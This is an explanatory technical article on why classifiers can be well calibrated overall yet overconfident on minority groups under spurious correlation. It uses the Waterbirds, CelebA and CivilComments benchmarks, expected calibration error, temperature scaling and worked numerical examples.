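# Classifiers that are calibrated on average but overconfident on minority groups under spurious correlation

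## The benchmarks, their groups and how calibration is measured

Image and text classifiers usually report a probability with each answer, and people tend to read it as the chance that the answer is right. A classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds may label a mallard in front of a bamboo forest "landbird" with a probability of 0.98, because nearly every bird with land behind it in the training photographs was a landbird. Yet over a whole test set, about 98% of the answers it gives with a probability near 0.98 may be correct. How can probabilities that are accurate on average be so far off for photographs like this one? How large is the error in practice, and can it be corrected?

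The background in this example is a spurious attribute, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. All birds against a land background form an attribute group. The waterbirds among them form a label-and-attribute group because they share both a label and a background. They are also a minority group, because there are few of them and they don't follow the correlation in the training data.

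### Three datasets

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this kind of failure. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land, so 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

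CelebA contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The third dataset, CivilComments, contains comments on online articles, and the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic identity, regardless of who wrote it.

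The training counts in the table below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). That paper's table swaps both the bird and the background labels for Waterbirds, so the 56 images appear there as landbirds on water. The table below follows the dataset's original construction.

| Dataset | Label | Training examples | Training examples |
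|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | 56 on land | 1,057 on water |
| CelebA | blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| CelebA | not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |
| CivilComments | not toxic | 90,337 naming an identity | 148,186 naming none |
| CivilComments | toxic | 17,784 naming an identity | 12,731 naming none |

The correlation is much stronger in some of these datasets than in others. In Waterbirds, 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. In CelebA, 2.0% of the men and 24.2% of the women are blond, so "not blond" is the likelier answer for both. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures the correlation with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when attribute and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines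 the other. It reports 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.02 for CivilComments. Gender is probably not the only shortcut in CelebA. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, trained a hair-colour classifier and found that its internal representation of non-blond people separated by age and by beard, although they had not given it those labels.

Researchers divide CivilComments into groups in several ways, so two calibration figures reported on it may describe rather different sets of comments. The most common version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data. It has 269,038 training, 45,180 validation and 133,782 test comments, each judged by at least ten crowdworkers. Eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White) crossed with the two labels give 16 groups.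 These overlap, since a comment can name several identities, and they leave out every comment that names none. The smallest group in the test set is the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still picks its worst group from the same 16. Yang and colleagues list only 148,304 training comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) assigns each comment to the first identity that matches, which leaves some groups very small, with 83 test comments for Jewish, 129 for gay or lesbian and 146 for Black.

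The link between identity and toxicity also varies by identity. By the test counts in *WILDS*, about 32% of comments that mention Black identity are toxic, against about 9% of those that mention Christians, which is below the 11% for the training data overall. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so the comments that a classifier wrongly flags because of an identity word do not belong to a small group in the way that waterbirds on land do. For this dataset, small attribute groups, such as all comments naming one identity, are often a more natural unit.

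The mix of groups at test time differs too. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between land and water in the validation and test sets, which hold 1,199 and 5,794 images, so that there would be enough minority images to measure accuracy on them. This raises the share of images that contradict the correlation from 5% in training to 50% at test. To compensate, they computed average accuracy by weighting each of the four groups by its share of the training set. Calibration error over the raw test images measures calibration when background no longer predicts the bird, while a re-weighted error measures it under the training mix. A claim that a model is calibrated "on average" on Waterbirds is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average was used. CelebA keeps its official split and CivilComments uses a random split by article, and neither test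 set was rebalanced.

### Confidence and calibration error

A neural network classifier first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

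The simplest measure on any set of examples is the signed calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence. For example, a classifier with mean confidence of 0.90 and accuracy of 60% on a group has a gap of +0.30. The signed gap can understate miscalibration because overconfidence on some examples in the set can cancel underconfidence on others.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops some of that cancelling. It sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of examples in it:

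$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, but three are enough to show how the method works. Suppose a classifier labels 200 photographs as follows.

| Bin | Photographs | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 |
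| High | 120 | 0.95 | 108 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.04. Mean confidence is 0.84 and accuracy is 0.82, so the signed gap is +0.02, a slight overconfidence. If the classifier instead got 22 right in the low bin and all 120 in the high bin, the differences in those two bins would keep their size but change sign. The ECE would still be 0.04, but accuracy would be 0.86 and the signed gap −0.02, a slight underconfidence.

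ECE has no sign, so a high ECE alone cannot show that a classifier is overconfident. Showing that requires the signed gap or the accuracy in each bin. On the same examples, ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign.

Overall ECE is the ECE of the whole test set. Worst-group ECE is the largest ECE in any of the groups that a study examines, and it depends heavily on how the study defines the groups. When groups are defined by label, part of any gap on a minority group may come from sorting the examples by a label that the classifier could not infer from the input. For example, suppose a classifier predicts "landbird" with confidence 0.9 for each of 100 photographs of birds over land, 90 of which show landbirds, and the photographs are too blurred for any better prediction. The classifier is perfectly calibrated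 over the 100 photographs. Yet on the 10 waterbirds its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is zero, a signed gap of +0.9, while on the 90 landbirds the gap is −0.1.

Attribute groups do not have this problem. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups at once, defines its groups by the input alone, as *MCGrad* (2025) explains. But an attribute group can contain a much smaller minority group. In the Waterbirds training set, the land-background group has 3,498 landbirds and only 56 waterbirds. Neither choice is always right, and worst-group ECE is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of group was used.

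Studies also differ in which probability they check. Guo and colleagues define calibration for the confidence in the predicted class, but for two-class methods they use the probability of the positive class. For a toxicity classifier, that is the probability of "toxic", so a comment with a probability of 0.1 is predicted "not toxic" with confidence 0.9. The ECE can depend on which probability is used. If half of a set of comments get a toxicity probability of 0.1 and 15% of them are toxic, while the other half get 0.9 and 95% of them are toxic, the positive-class probabilities are all 0.05 too low and their ECE is 0.05. Measured on the predicted class, all the comments have confidence 0.9 and share a bin. Accuracy is 85% in one half and 95% in the other, which averages to 90%, so the ECE is zero. The direction of the error can also differ, because a toxicity probability that is too high makes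 a "not toxic" prediction underconfident.

The metrics' names are also an unreliable guide to what they measure. Guo and colleagues use MCE for maximum calibration error, the largest difference in any single bin, but in *MCGrad* it means multicalibration error, a maximum over groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports a metric called maxECE alongside ordinary ECE on CelebA and CivilComments. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), on gender bias in language models, uses a class-conditional ECE and a Gender-ECE.

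### Why small groups look worse than they are

Binned ECE is biased upward, and the bias is largest where examples are fewest. As Guo and colleagues note, observed accuracy in a bin is an unbiased estimate of the true accuracy. But ECE uses the absolute difference between that estimate and the confidence, so chance deviations in both directions add to the total. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has ten examples in a bin at confidence 0.8, observed accuracy differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average. With a thousand examples, the average difference is about 0.01. The expected difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of examples.

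ECE is biased upwards on small samples, which matters for minority groups. If blond men are as common in CelebA's test set of 19,962 faces as in its training set, there are about 170 of them. With 15 bins and confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have an ECE of about 0.07 on this group, compared with less than 0.01 on the whole test set. Taking the worst of several groups raises the figure further, because the maximum is more likely to come from a group whose ECE is high by chance. Comparing overall ECE with worst-group ECE therefore tends to show a gap even where there is none. The bias shrinks when the true calibration error is large and in one direction, so it can account for a few percentage points of ECE on a group of this size but hardly for thirty. The signed gap on a group chosen in advance does not have this bias, though it is noisy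 when there are few examples.

There are partial remedies. The *WILDS* version of CivilComments merged rare identities and tripled the original test set, so that every identity has at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments. *The Confidence Trap* uses bins that hold equal numbers of examples, which avoids nearly empty ones. *MCGrad* replaces fixed bins with the interval of scores over which mean prediction and mean label differ most. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* keeps 15 equal-width bins and gives confidence intervals, which are wide for its smallest groups. According to that paper, other bins would change the absolute values but not which methods do better.

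### Temperature scaling and the training methods

The standard repair for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence by bringing the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 raises confidence. Scaling never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting $T$ means minimising the average negative log-likelihood on held-out data, so $T$ depends on which groups those data contain. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. It cut ECE from 9.19% to 1.85% for a network that recognised 200 bird species in photographs from the same Caltech-UCSD collection.

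Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 of the 4,795 training images, which barely affect the average, so a network can achieve a low average loss and still fail on them. Robust training is any method meant to raise worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups examined. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group by keeping a weight for each group and raising the weights of groups with high loss during training. Reweighting makes small groups count for more from the start, usually by drawing examples from every group equally often. Subsampling balances the groups by discarding examples until each group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 images in Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining takes a network trained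 by ERM, keeps its internal features fixed and refits only the final layer on data balanced across groups.

ERM's worst-group accuracy varies widely with the training settings and how they are chosen. Three studies fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings and got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. Yang and colleagues chose their settings without group labels and got 69.1% on the worst group. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point that did best on the worst group of the validation set, and got 85.5% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracies were 41.1%, 57.6% and 79.7%, in the same order. The calibration gap measured on an ERM model depends on these choices as much as on the dataset.

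## How one temperature can fit the average and miss a small group

Temperature scaling fits a single number to held-out data that usually mix several groups. The scaled network can therefore have an overall ECE of zero while being slightly too cautious on most images and far too confident on a few. The reason is mostly arithmetic and has little to do with neural networks.

### How group errors cancel

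Divide a test set of $n$ examples into groups that do not overlap, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$. Mean confidence over the whole set is the average of the groups' mean confidences, weighted by group size, and the same holds for accuracy. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,(\mathrm{conf}_g - \mathrm{acc}_g)$$

The overall signed gap is the average of the group gaps, weighted by group size, so gaps of opposite sign cancel. If a minority group makes up 5% of the data, the majority outnumbers it 19 to 1, and one point of underconfidence on the majority offsets 19 points of overconfidence on the minority.

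ECE averages the examples in each bin before taking absolute values, so errors from different groups can also cancel within a bin. With the same bins throughout, overall ECE is at most the size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs. It can be far lower, even zero when every group is badly miscalibrated.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a lender assigns every member of a community the same probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. These predictions are perfectly calibrated over the community but much too low for the members who are almost certain to repay. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many groups. The groups may overlap, but a computation of limited complexity must be able to determine membership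 in each one from a person's data.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-class network labels 1,000 held-out images. It gets 931 of 950 majority images right (98%) and 25 of 50 minority images (50%). Suppose also that the margin, meaning the larger logit minus the smaller, is 6 for every image. With two classes, confidence depends only on the margin $m$ and the temperature $T$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

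Without scaling ($T = 1$), the network's confidence is 99.8% on every image, but it classifies only 956 of the 1,000 images correctly. The fitted temperature of 1.95 lowers its confidence to 95.6%, which matches its accuracy.

| Group | Accuracy | Signed gap before scaling | Signed gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (950) | 98% | +1.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Minority (50) | 50% | +49.8 points | +45.6 points |
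| All (1,000) | 95.6% | +4.2 points | 0 |

All the images have the same confidence, so they share a bin and overall ECE is zero after scaling. Worst-group ECE is still 45.6%. Before scaling, the classifier was overconfident on both groups, and the overall ECE of 4.2% was at least some sign of the problem. Scaling removed that sign but reduced the minority group's gap of nearly 50 points by only about 4.

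### The condition that fixes the temperature

Why does the fit settle on 95.6%? Let $c_i$ be 1 if the network is right on held-out example $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and write $\beta$ for $1/T$. The average negative log-likelihood is

$$L(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[c_i \log q_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\bigr], \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m_i}}$$

As $\beta$ increases, $\log q_i$ changes at the rate $m_i(1-q_i)$ and $\log(1-q_i)$ at the rate $-m_i q_i$. A correct answer therefore contributes $m_i(1-q_i)$ to the slope of the log-likelihood and a wrong one contributes $-m_i q_i$. Both are equal to $m_i(c_i - q_i)$. At the minimum of the loss the contributions add up to zero:

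$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,(c_i - q_i) = 0$$

When all the margins are equal, $m_i$ drops out and mean confidence must equal accuracy over the pool, which is 95.6% here. The majority contributes 950 × 6 × (0.98 − 0.956) = +136.8 to the sum, and the minority contributes 50 × 6 × (0.50 − 0.956) = −136.8. The condition requires only that these contributions cancel, so confidence need not match accuracy within either group.

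Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, derive the same condition for any number of classes. They also prove that the loss is convex in $\beta$ and has a unique minimum if the held-out set contains at least one mistake. With two classes, the minimum lies at a finite temperature as long as the correct answers account for more than half of the total margin. If the held-out set contains no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and confidence rises toward 100%. They warn that this can happen when the held-out set is too small. It could also happen if the set contains hardly any minority images, since most of the mistakes may be on those images.

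Guo and colleagues derive the condition in another way. Temperature scaling gives the held-out examples the most spread-out (highest-entropy) probabilities for which the average logit of the true class equals the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. Both averages run over the whole held-out set, so again there is one equation for the pool.

The problem also occurs when the margins are unequal. Suppose the network is less confident on the minority images, with a margin of 3 there and 6 on the majority. The fitted temperature is then 1.71, and confidence is 97.1% on the majority and 85.2% on the minority. The lower margin reduces overconfidence on the minority, but confidence there still exceeds accuracy by 35.2 points, while overall ECE is only 2.6%.

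In this version the overall signed gap is also nonzero, at +0.9 points, because the condition gives more weight to examples with larger margins. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative, due to Clarté and colleagues, that chooses the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. This would make the overall gap zero by construction. The classifier would still be 33.5 points overconfident on the minority, and it would be 1.8 points underconfident on the majority.

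### How the held-out mix divides the error

With equal margins again and the same two accuracies, a held-out set of 500 images from each group has an overall accuracy of 74%, so the fitted confidence is also 74%. Overall ECE is again zero, even though the classifier is 24 points underconfident on the majority and 24 points overconfident on the minority.

In general, if the minority's share of the held-out set is $w$ and the two accuracies are $a_{\text{maj}}$ and $a_{\text{min}}$, the fitted gaps are

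$$\text{minority gap} = (1-w)(a_{\text{maj}} - a_{\text{min}}), \qquad \text{majority gap} = -w\,(a_{\text{maj}} - a_{\text{min}})$$

The gaps always differ by $a_{\text{maj}} - a_{\text{min}}$, which is 48 points in this example. Changing the temperature moves both gaps up or down by the same amount. The rows of the next table use the same network and differ only in the data used to fit the temperature.

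| Minority share of held-out set | Fitted confidence | Majority gap | Minority gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5% | −0.5 points | +47.5 points |
| 5% | 95.6% | −2.4 points | +45.6 points |
| 20% | 88.4% | −9.6 points | +38.4 points |
| 50% | 74.0% | −24.0 points | +24.0 points |
| 100% | 50.0% | −48.0 points | 0 |

None of these rows is correct for every purpose. A confidence of 74% is less misleading about the minority, but it is 21.6 points too low on average if 95% of the images in use come from the majority. Conversely, a temperature fitted at a 5% minority share and then tested on equal groups gives a confidence of 95.6%, which is 21.6 points above the accuracy of 74%.

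Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. Waterbirds violates this assumption because only its validation and test sets are balanced. A temperature fitted on the validation set suits the test set but would probably be too high for photographs in the training proportions. In CelebA, blond men are less than 1% of the training images. If the held-out images have a similar mix, the fit is close to the first row of the table, and blond men have almost no influence on it.

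### The 50% limit

With two classes, no temperature can remove overconfidence on a group whose accuracy $a$ is below 50%, whatever the mix of groups in the held-out data. The predicted class is the one with the larger logit, so the margin $m$ is at least zero. For any positive temperature $T$, $e^{-m/T}$ is then at most 1, so confidence $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$ is at least one half. Mean confidence on the group is therefore at least 50%, and the signed gap is at least $0.5 - a$, which is positive.

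The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Confidence in a two-class task is never below 50%, so that group is at least 8.9 points overconfident at every temperature. Getting close to 8.9 would require a temperature so high that confidence was near 50% on every image, which would leave a group with 98% accuracy almost 48 points underconfident.

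The limit also applies to more flexible methods that keep the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro mention several in which a neural network chooses a separate temperature for each input. These could lower confidence on the minority without changing it on the majority, but in a two-class problem they could not lower it below 50%. A 40% probability for "landbird" means 60% for "waterbird", so the classifier would have to change its answer. If a group's accuracy is below 50%, the classifier has to change some of its predictions for that group before its confidence can match its accuracy.

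The limit is weaker with more classes. Guo and colleagues note that confidence approaches $1/K$ as the temperature grows, where $K$ is the number of classes. For 200 bird species that is 0.5%, so the limit would rarely matter. Waterbirds, CelebA hair colour and CivilComments each have two classes, so their limit is 50%.

### Why more flexible curves do not separate the groups

Temperature scaling has only one parameter. Two older methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, are more flexible. Platt scaling takes the logit $z$ for the positive class and returns $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to held-out data. For two classes, temperature scaling is the special case where $b=0$ and $a=1/T$. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, choosing the steps that minimise squared error.

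The offset $b$ lets Platt scaling correct "waterbird" and "landbird" predictions by different amounts, which helps if most mistakes fall in one predicted class. Isotonic regression can correct errors that are large at some scores and small at others.

But both methods use only the score as input. Suppose two groups have the same score $s$, and a fraction $r_1$ of the first group and $r_2$ of the second are positive. A recalibration function $h$ gives both groups the probability $h(s)$, so its errors are $h(s) - r_1$ and $h(s) - r_2$. These errors differ by $|r_1 - r_2|$ for every $h$. Squared error at that score is lowest when $h(s)$ equals the pooled fraction of positives, which is again closer to the larger group's fraction.

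*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier. Of the people it gives a probability of 0.6, 60% have cancer, but they could include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The paper calls the resulting error the grouping loss. For squared error, this is the variance of the true probabilities among examples with the same score. The total expected loss is the sum of the grouping loss, the calibration loss and an irreducible loss from randomness in the labels. The calibration loss measures how far each score is from the average true probability of the examples that have it.

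In the worked example, the between-group variance in correctness is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.48², or about 0.011. If the groups were the same size, it would be about 0.058. Recalibration can reduce the calibration loss to zero in both cases, but it doesn't change the between-group variance. The grouping loss may even increase if recalibration merges scores that were previously distinct, as isotonic regression can.

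How much this matters depends on the data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image networks and found substantial grouping loss for most of them on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A single score may be adequate when the test data resemble the training data, but it may not be when a spurious correlation fails in the test data.

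The cancellation can also hide the groups themselves. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) simulated three clusters of inputs. The classifier's log-odds were correct in one cluster, one unit too high in another, and one unit too low in the third. At a predicted probability of 0.5, one unit of log-odds is an error of about 23 percentage points. A plot of observed frequency against predicted probability still looked close to calibrated, because the errors in the two miscalibrated clusters cancelled. Finding the clusters required the inputs, so the researchers learned a representation that places inputs with similar errors close together and averaged the errors locally. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, although the method had no cluster labels.

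Guo and colleagues found that more flexible methods usually did no better than temperature scaling, and concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional". Their main evidence was overall ECE, which can be just as low when large group errors remain but cancel out, so it can't establish that one parameter is enough for every group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, also point out that neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling guarantees calibration on subgroups. A model may still need correction even if its fitted temperature is 1. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* obtained 1.0 for a CivilComments model whose miscalibration was concentrated in comments naming an identity.

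### Near-zero ECE with large errors along a feature

Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, had already put the problem in a general form. Instead of fixed groups, they take any variable $V$, such as a patient's age or the length of a review. The variable need not be an input to the classifier. At each value $v$ they compare the classifier's accuracy with its mean confidence, and they average the absolute difference over the data:

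$$\mathrm{VECE} = \mathbb{E}_v\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(v) - \mathrm{conf}(v)\,\bigr|$$

They call this the variable-based expected calibration error. They estimate it the same way as ECE, but with bins over $V$ instead of confidence.

Their first theorem states that a classifier with $K$ classes can have an ECE of zero and a VECE of $0.5 - 1/(2K)$, which is 0.25 for two classes, although their construction only gets arbitrarily close to these values. For two classes, they place all confidences in a narrow band around 0.75, independent of $V$. Accuracy is close to 100% on the half of the data where $V$ is low and close to 50% on the other half. Average accuracy is therefore about 75% at every confidence, and ECE approaches zero as the band narrows. However, confidence is about 25 points too low on the first half and 25 points too high on the second. The worked example with equal groups is nearly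 the same case, with a VECE of 0.24 when $V$ is the group.

VECE can exceed 0.25. The construction keeps accuracy at or above chance on both halves, but a spurious correlation can push a group below chance. If accuracy were 100% on one half and 20% on the other, with 60% confidence throughout, ECE would still be zero and VECE would be 0.40.

A second theorem shows that the opposite can also happen, with zero VECE and large ECE, so neither measure can replace the other. This happens if low scores are underconfident and high scores are overconfident to the same extent at every value of $V$.

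The third result is that ECE equals VECE, and so can be trusted, if a classifier is overconfident at every score and at every value of $V$. All the differences then have the same sign, so nothing cancels, and both measures reduce to the overall signed gap. The same is true of consistent underconfidence. Many networks are overconfident throughout before recalibration. Recalibration lowers their confidence until some examples are underconfident, and then the two measures can diverge.

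Kelly and Smyth observed this on real data. They compared standard methods, which use only the score, with their own method, which also uses $V$. Their method fits a small decision tree on $V$ alone, splits the held-out data by the tree's leaves, and recalibrates each part separately. The table gives ECE followed by VECE, in percent. The middle column shows the score-based method that the paper selected as best for each dataset.

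| Task and variable | Uncalibrated | Best score-based method | Method using the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, by age | 20.67 / 20.67 | 1.65 / 9.59 | 1.64 / 2.11 |
| Bank deposit subscription, by age | 4.69 / 4.69 | 2.38 / 2.83 | 2.10 / 0.52 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews, by length | 1.93 / 1.93 | 1.73 / 0.37 | 1.70 / 0.23 |
| Ten-class images, by human reaction time | 1.90 / 1.92 | 0.80 / 1.12 | 1.18 / 0.86 |

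The income data are the clearest case. The uncalibrated network was close to 100% confident at every age, although its error rate was much higher for people around 50 than for the young or the old. Recalibration by score lowered confidence by about the same amount at all ages, which left the network overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and underconfident for everyone else. The calibration error at the worst age was 23.4 points. With more than 1,300 test examples in each age bin, chance could account for only about one point of the 9.59% VECE.

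The effect was smaller on the other datasets. The Yelp model had a final VECE of 0.37%, about what chance alone would produce in a test set of that size, so recalibration by score was enough there. A model with a low ECE can still have large calibration errors along a feature, but not every such model does.

VECE can also understate overconfidence in minority groups, because it too is an average weighted by size. In the example with 950 and 50 images, it is only 4.6%, although the minority is 45.6 points overconfident. Kelly and Smyth also define a worst-case error, the largest difference at any value of $V$, which would reveal the minority, but they caution that it is hard to estimate from small samples. Their tree has a similar limitation because each leaf must hold at least a tenth of the held-out data, so a group with a 5% share could never have its own leaf.

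Separate corrections can still help when the groups are large enough and known in advance. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a study of voice disorder detection, found that calibrating each group separately worked better than one global correction, sometimes by a wide margin. *MT-CC* (2026) fitted several temperatures to networks that learn new classes in stages. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, using two temperatures instead of one lowered ECE from 6.03% to 4.49%. Adding a third and a fourth brought no further gain, and a fifth raised ECE to 4.79%, possibly because each temperature was then fitted on fewer examples.

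A separate temperature could be fitted for each background, since the background is visible in the photograph. But if the data follow the training proportions, landbirds vastly outnumber waterbirds on land, so the waterbirds would still have little influence on the fit. Using a temperature for waterbirds on land alone would require already knowing that the bird is a waterbird, which is what the classifier is meant to predict.

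## Why errors on minority groups come with high confidence

In a photograph of a waterbird over land, the bird is evidence for one label and the background is evidence for the other. The two are rarely equally strong, so the predicted probability need not be near 0.5. When the background is the stronger evidence, the classifier can be both wrong and confident.

### How evidence adds up

The log-odds of "waterbird" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "landbird". Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, +1 to 73% and +3 to 95%. In a two-class network, they equal the "waterbird" logit minus the "landbird" logit. When pieces of evidence are independent given the label, their contributions to the log-odds add up.

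Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. A land background is then 19 times as likely behind a landbird as behind a waterbird, so it adds −log 19, or −2.94, to the log-odds of "waterbird". Suppose the bird's bill, feet and plumage add 1, which alone would give a 73% probability of "waterbird". The total is −1.94 over land, or 87% confidence in "landbird", and +3.94 over water, or 98% confidence in "waterbird".

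Yang and colleagues write this split in a general form. They treat an input $x$ as a set of core features, which belong to the label, plus an attribute $a$:

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The three factors are the core, attribute and class terms. With two classes, the denominators cancel in the ratio of the class probabilities, so the logarithm of that ratio is a sum of three numbers, which are +1, −2.94 and 0 in the example. A spurious correlation raises confidence in the label that usually goes with the attribute through the attribute term, while class imbalance raises confidence in the more common label through the class term.

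If the attribute is independent of the core features given the label, the last two terms follow from the training counts that Idrissi and colleagues give for the three datasets. The sums use unrounded figures.

| Label and attribute | Class term | Attribute term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, land background | −1.20 | −2.94 | −4.13 |
| Waterbird, water background | −1.20 | +2.94 | +1.75 |
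| Blond, man | −1.74 | −2.13 | −3.88 |
| Blond, woman | −1.74 | +0.60 | −1.14 |
| Toxic, identity named | −2.06 | +0.43 | −1.63 |
| Toxic, no identity named | −2.06 | −0.40 | −2.45 |

For a waterbird over land, the class and attribute terms both favour "landbird". To outweigh them, the bird's own features must contribute more than 4.13 to the log-odds of "waterbird", which by itself would correspond to a probability of 98.4%. A landbird over water has to overcome only 1.75. In CivilComments, naming an identity changes the log-odds of "toxic" by just 0.83, and the class term contributes most of the total. Yang and colleagues list that dataset under attribute and class imbalance, not under spurious correlation.

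### Three predictors in a Gaussian model

A model with two noisy features can be used to compare how much weight a predictor should give to the background. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used a version with 100 core and 100 spurious dimensions, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reduces to one of each. The core feature $z_c$ is normally distributed around $+\mu_c$ for waterbirds and $-\mu_c$ for landbirds, and the spurious feature $z_s$ around $+\mu_s$ for water and $-\mu_s$ for land. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. Garg and colleagues set $\mu_c = 1$ and $\mu_s = 2$ for what they call a Waterbirds-like regime, so the background is easier to identify than the bird.

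If the background agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, Bayes' rule gives these log-odds for "waterbird":

$$2\mu_c z_c + \log\frac{\rho\, e^{\mu_s z_s} + (1-\rho)\,e^{-\mu_s z_s}}{(1-\rho)\,e^{\mu_s z_s} + \rho\, e^{-\mu_s z_s}}$$

The second part, the background's contribution, always lies between $-\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ and $+\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, or ±2.94 for $\rho = 0.95$. Even a background that is clearly forest can't contribute more than that, because one waterbird in twenty appears over land.

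A predictor fitted only to the majority groups has no such limit. Its log-odds, $2\mu_c z_c + 2\mu_s z_s$, keep falling as the background looks more like land. For a typical waterbird over land, with $z_c = 1$ and $z_s = -2$, the Bayes predictor has log-odds of −0.94 and is 72% confident in "landbird". The predictor fitted to the majority has log-odds of −6 and is 99.8% confident.

The next table compares both with a predictor that ignores the background, using $\rho = 0.95$ throughout. Overall accuracy assumes data in the same proportions as the training set.

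| Predictor | Overall accuracy | Minority accuracy | Minority confidence | Minority gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the background | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Bayes rule for the training mix | 95% | 36% | 79% | +43 points |
| Fitted to the majority only | 94% | 9% | 95% | +86 points |

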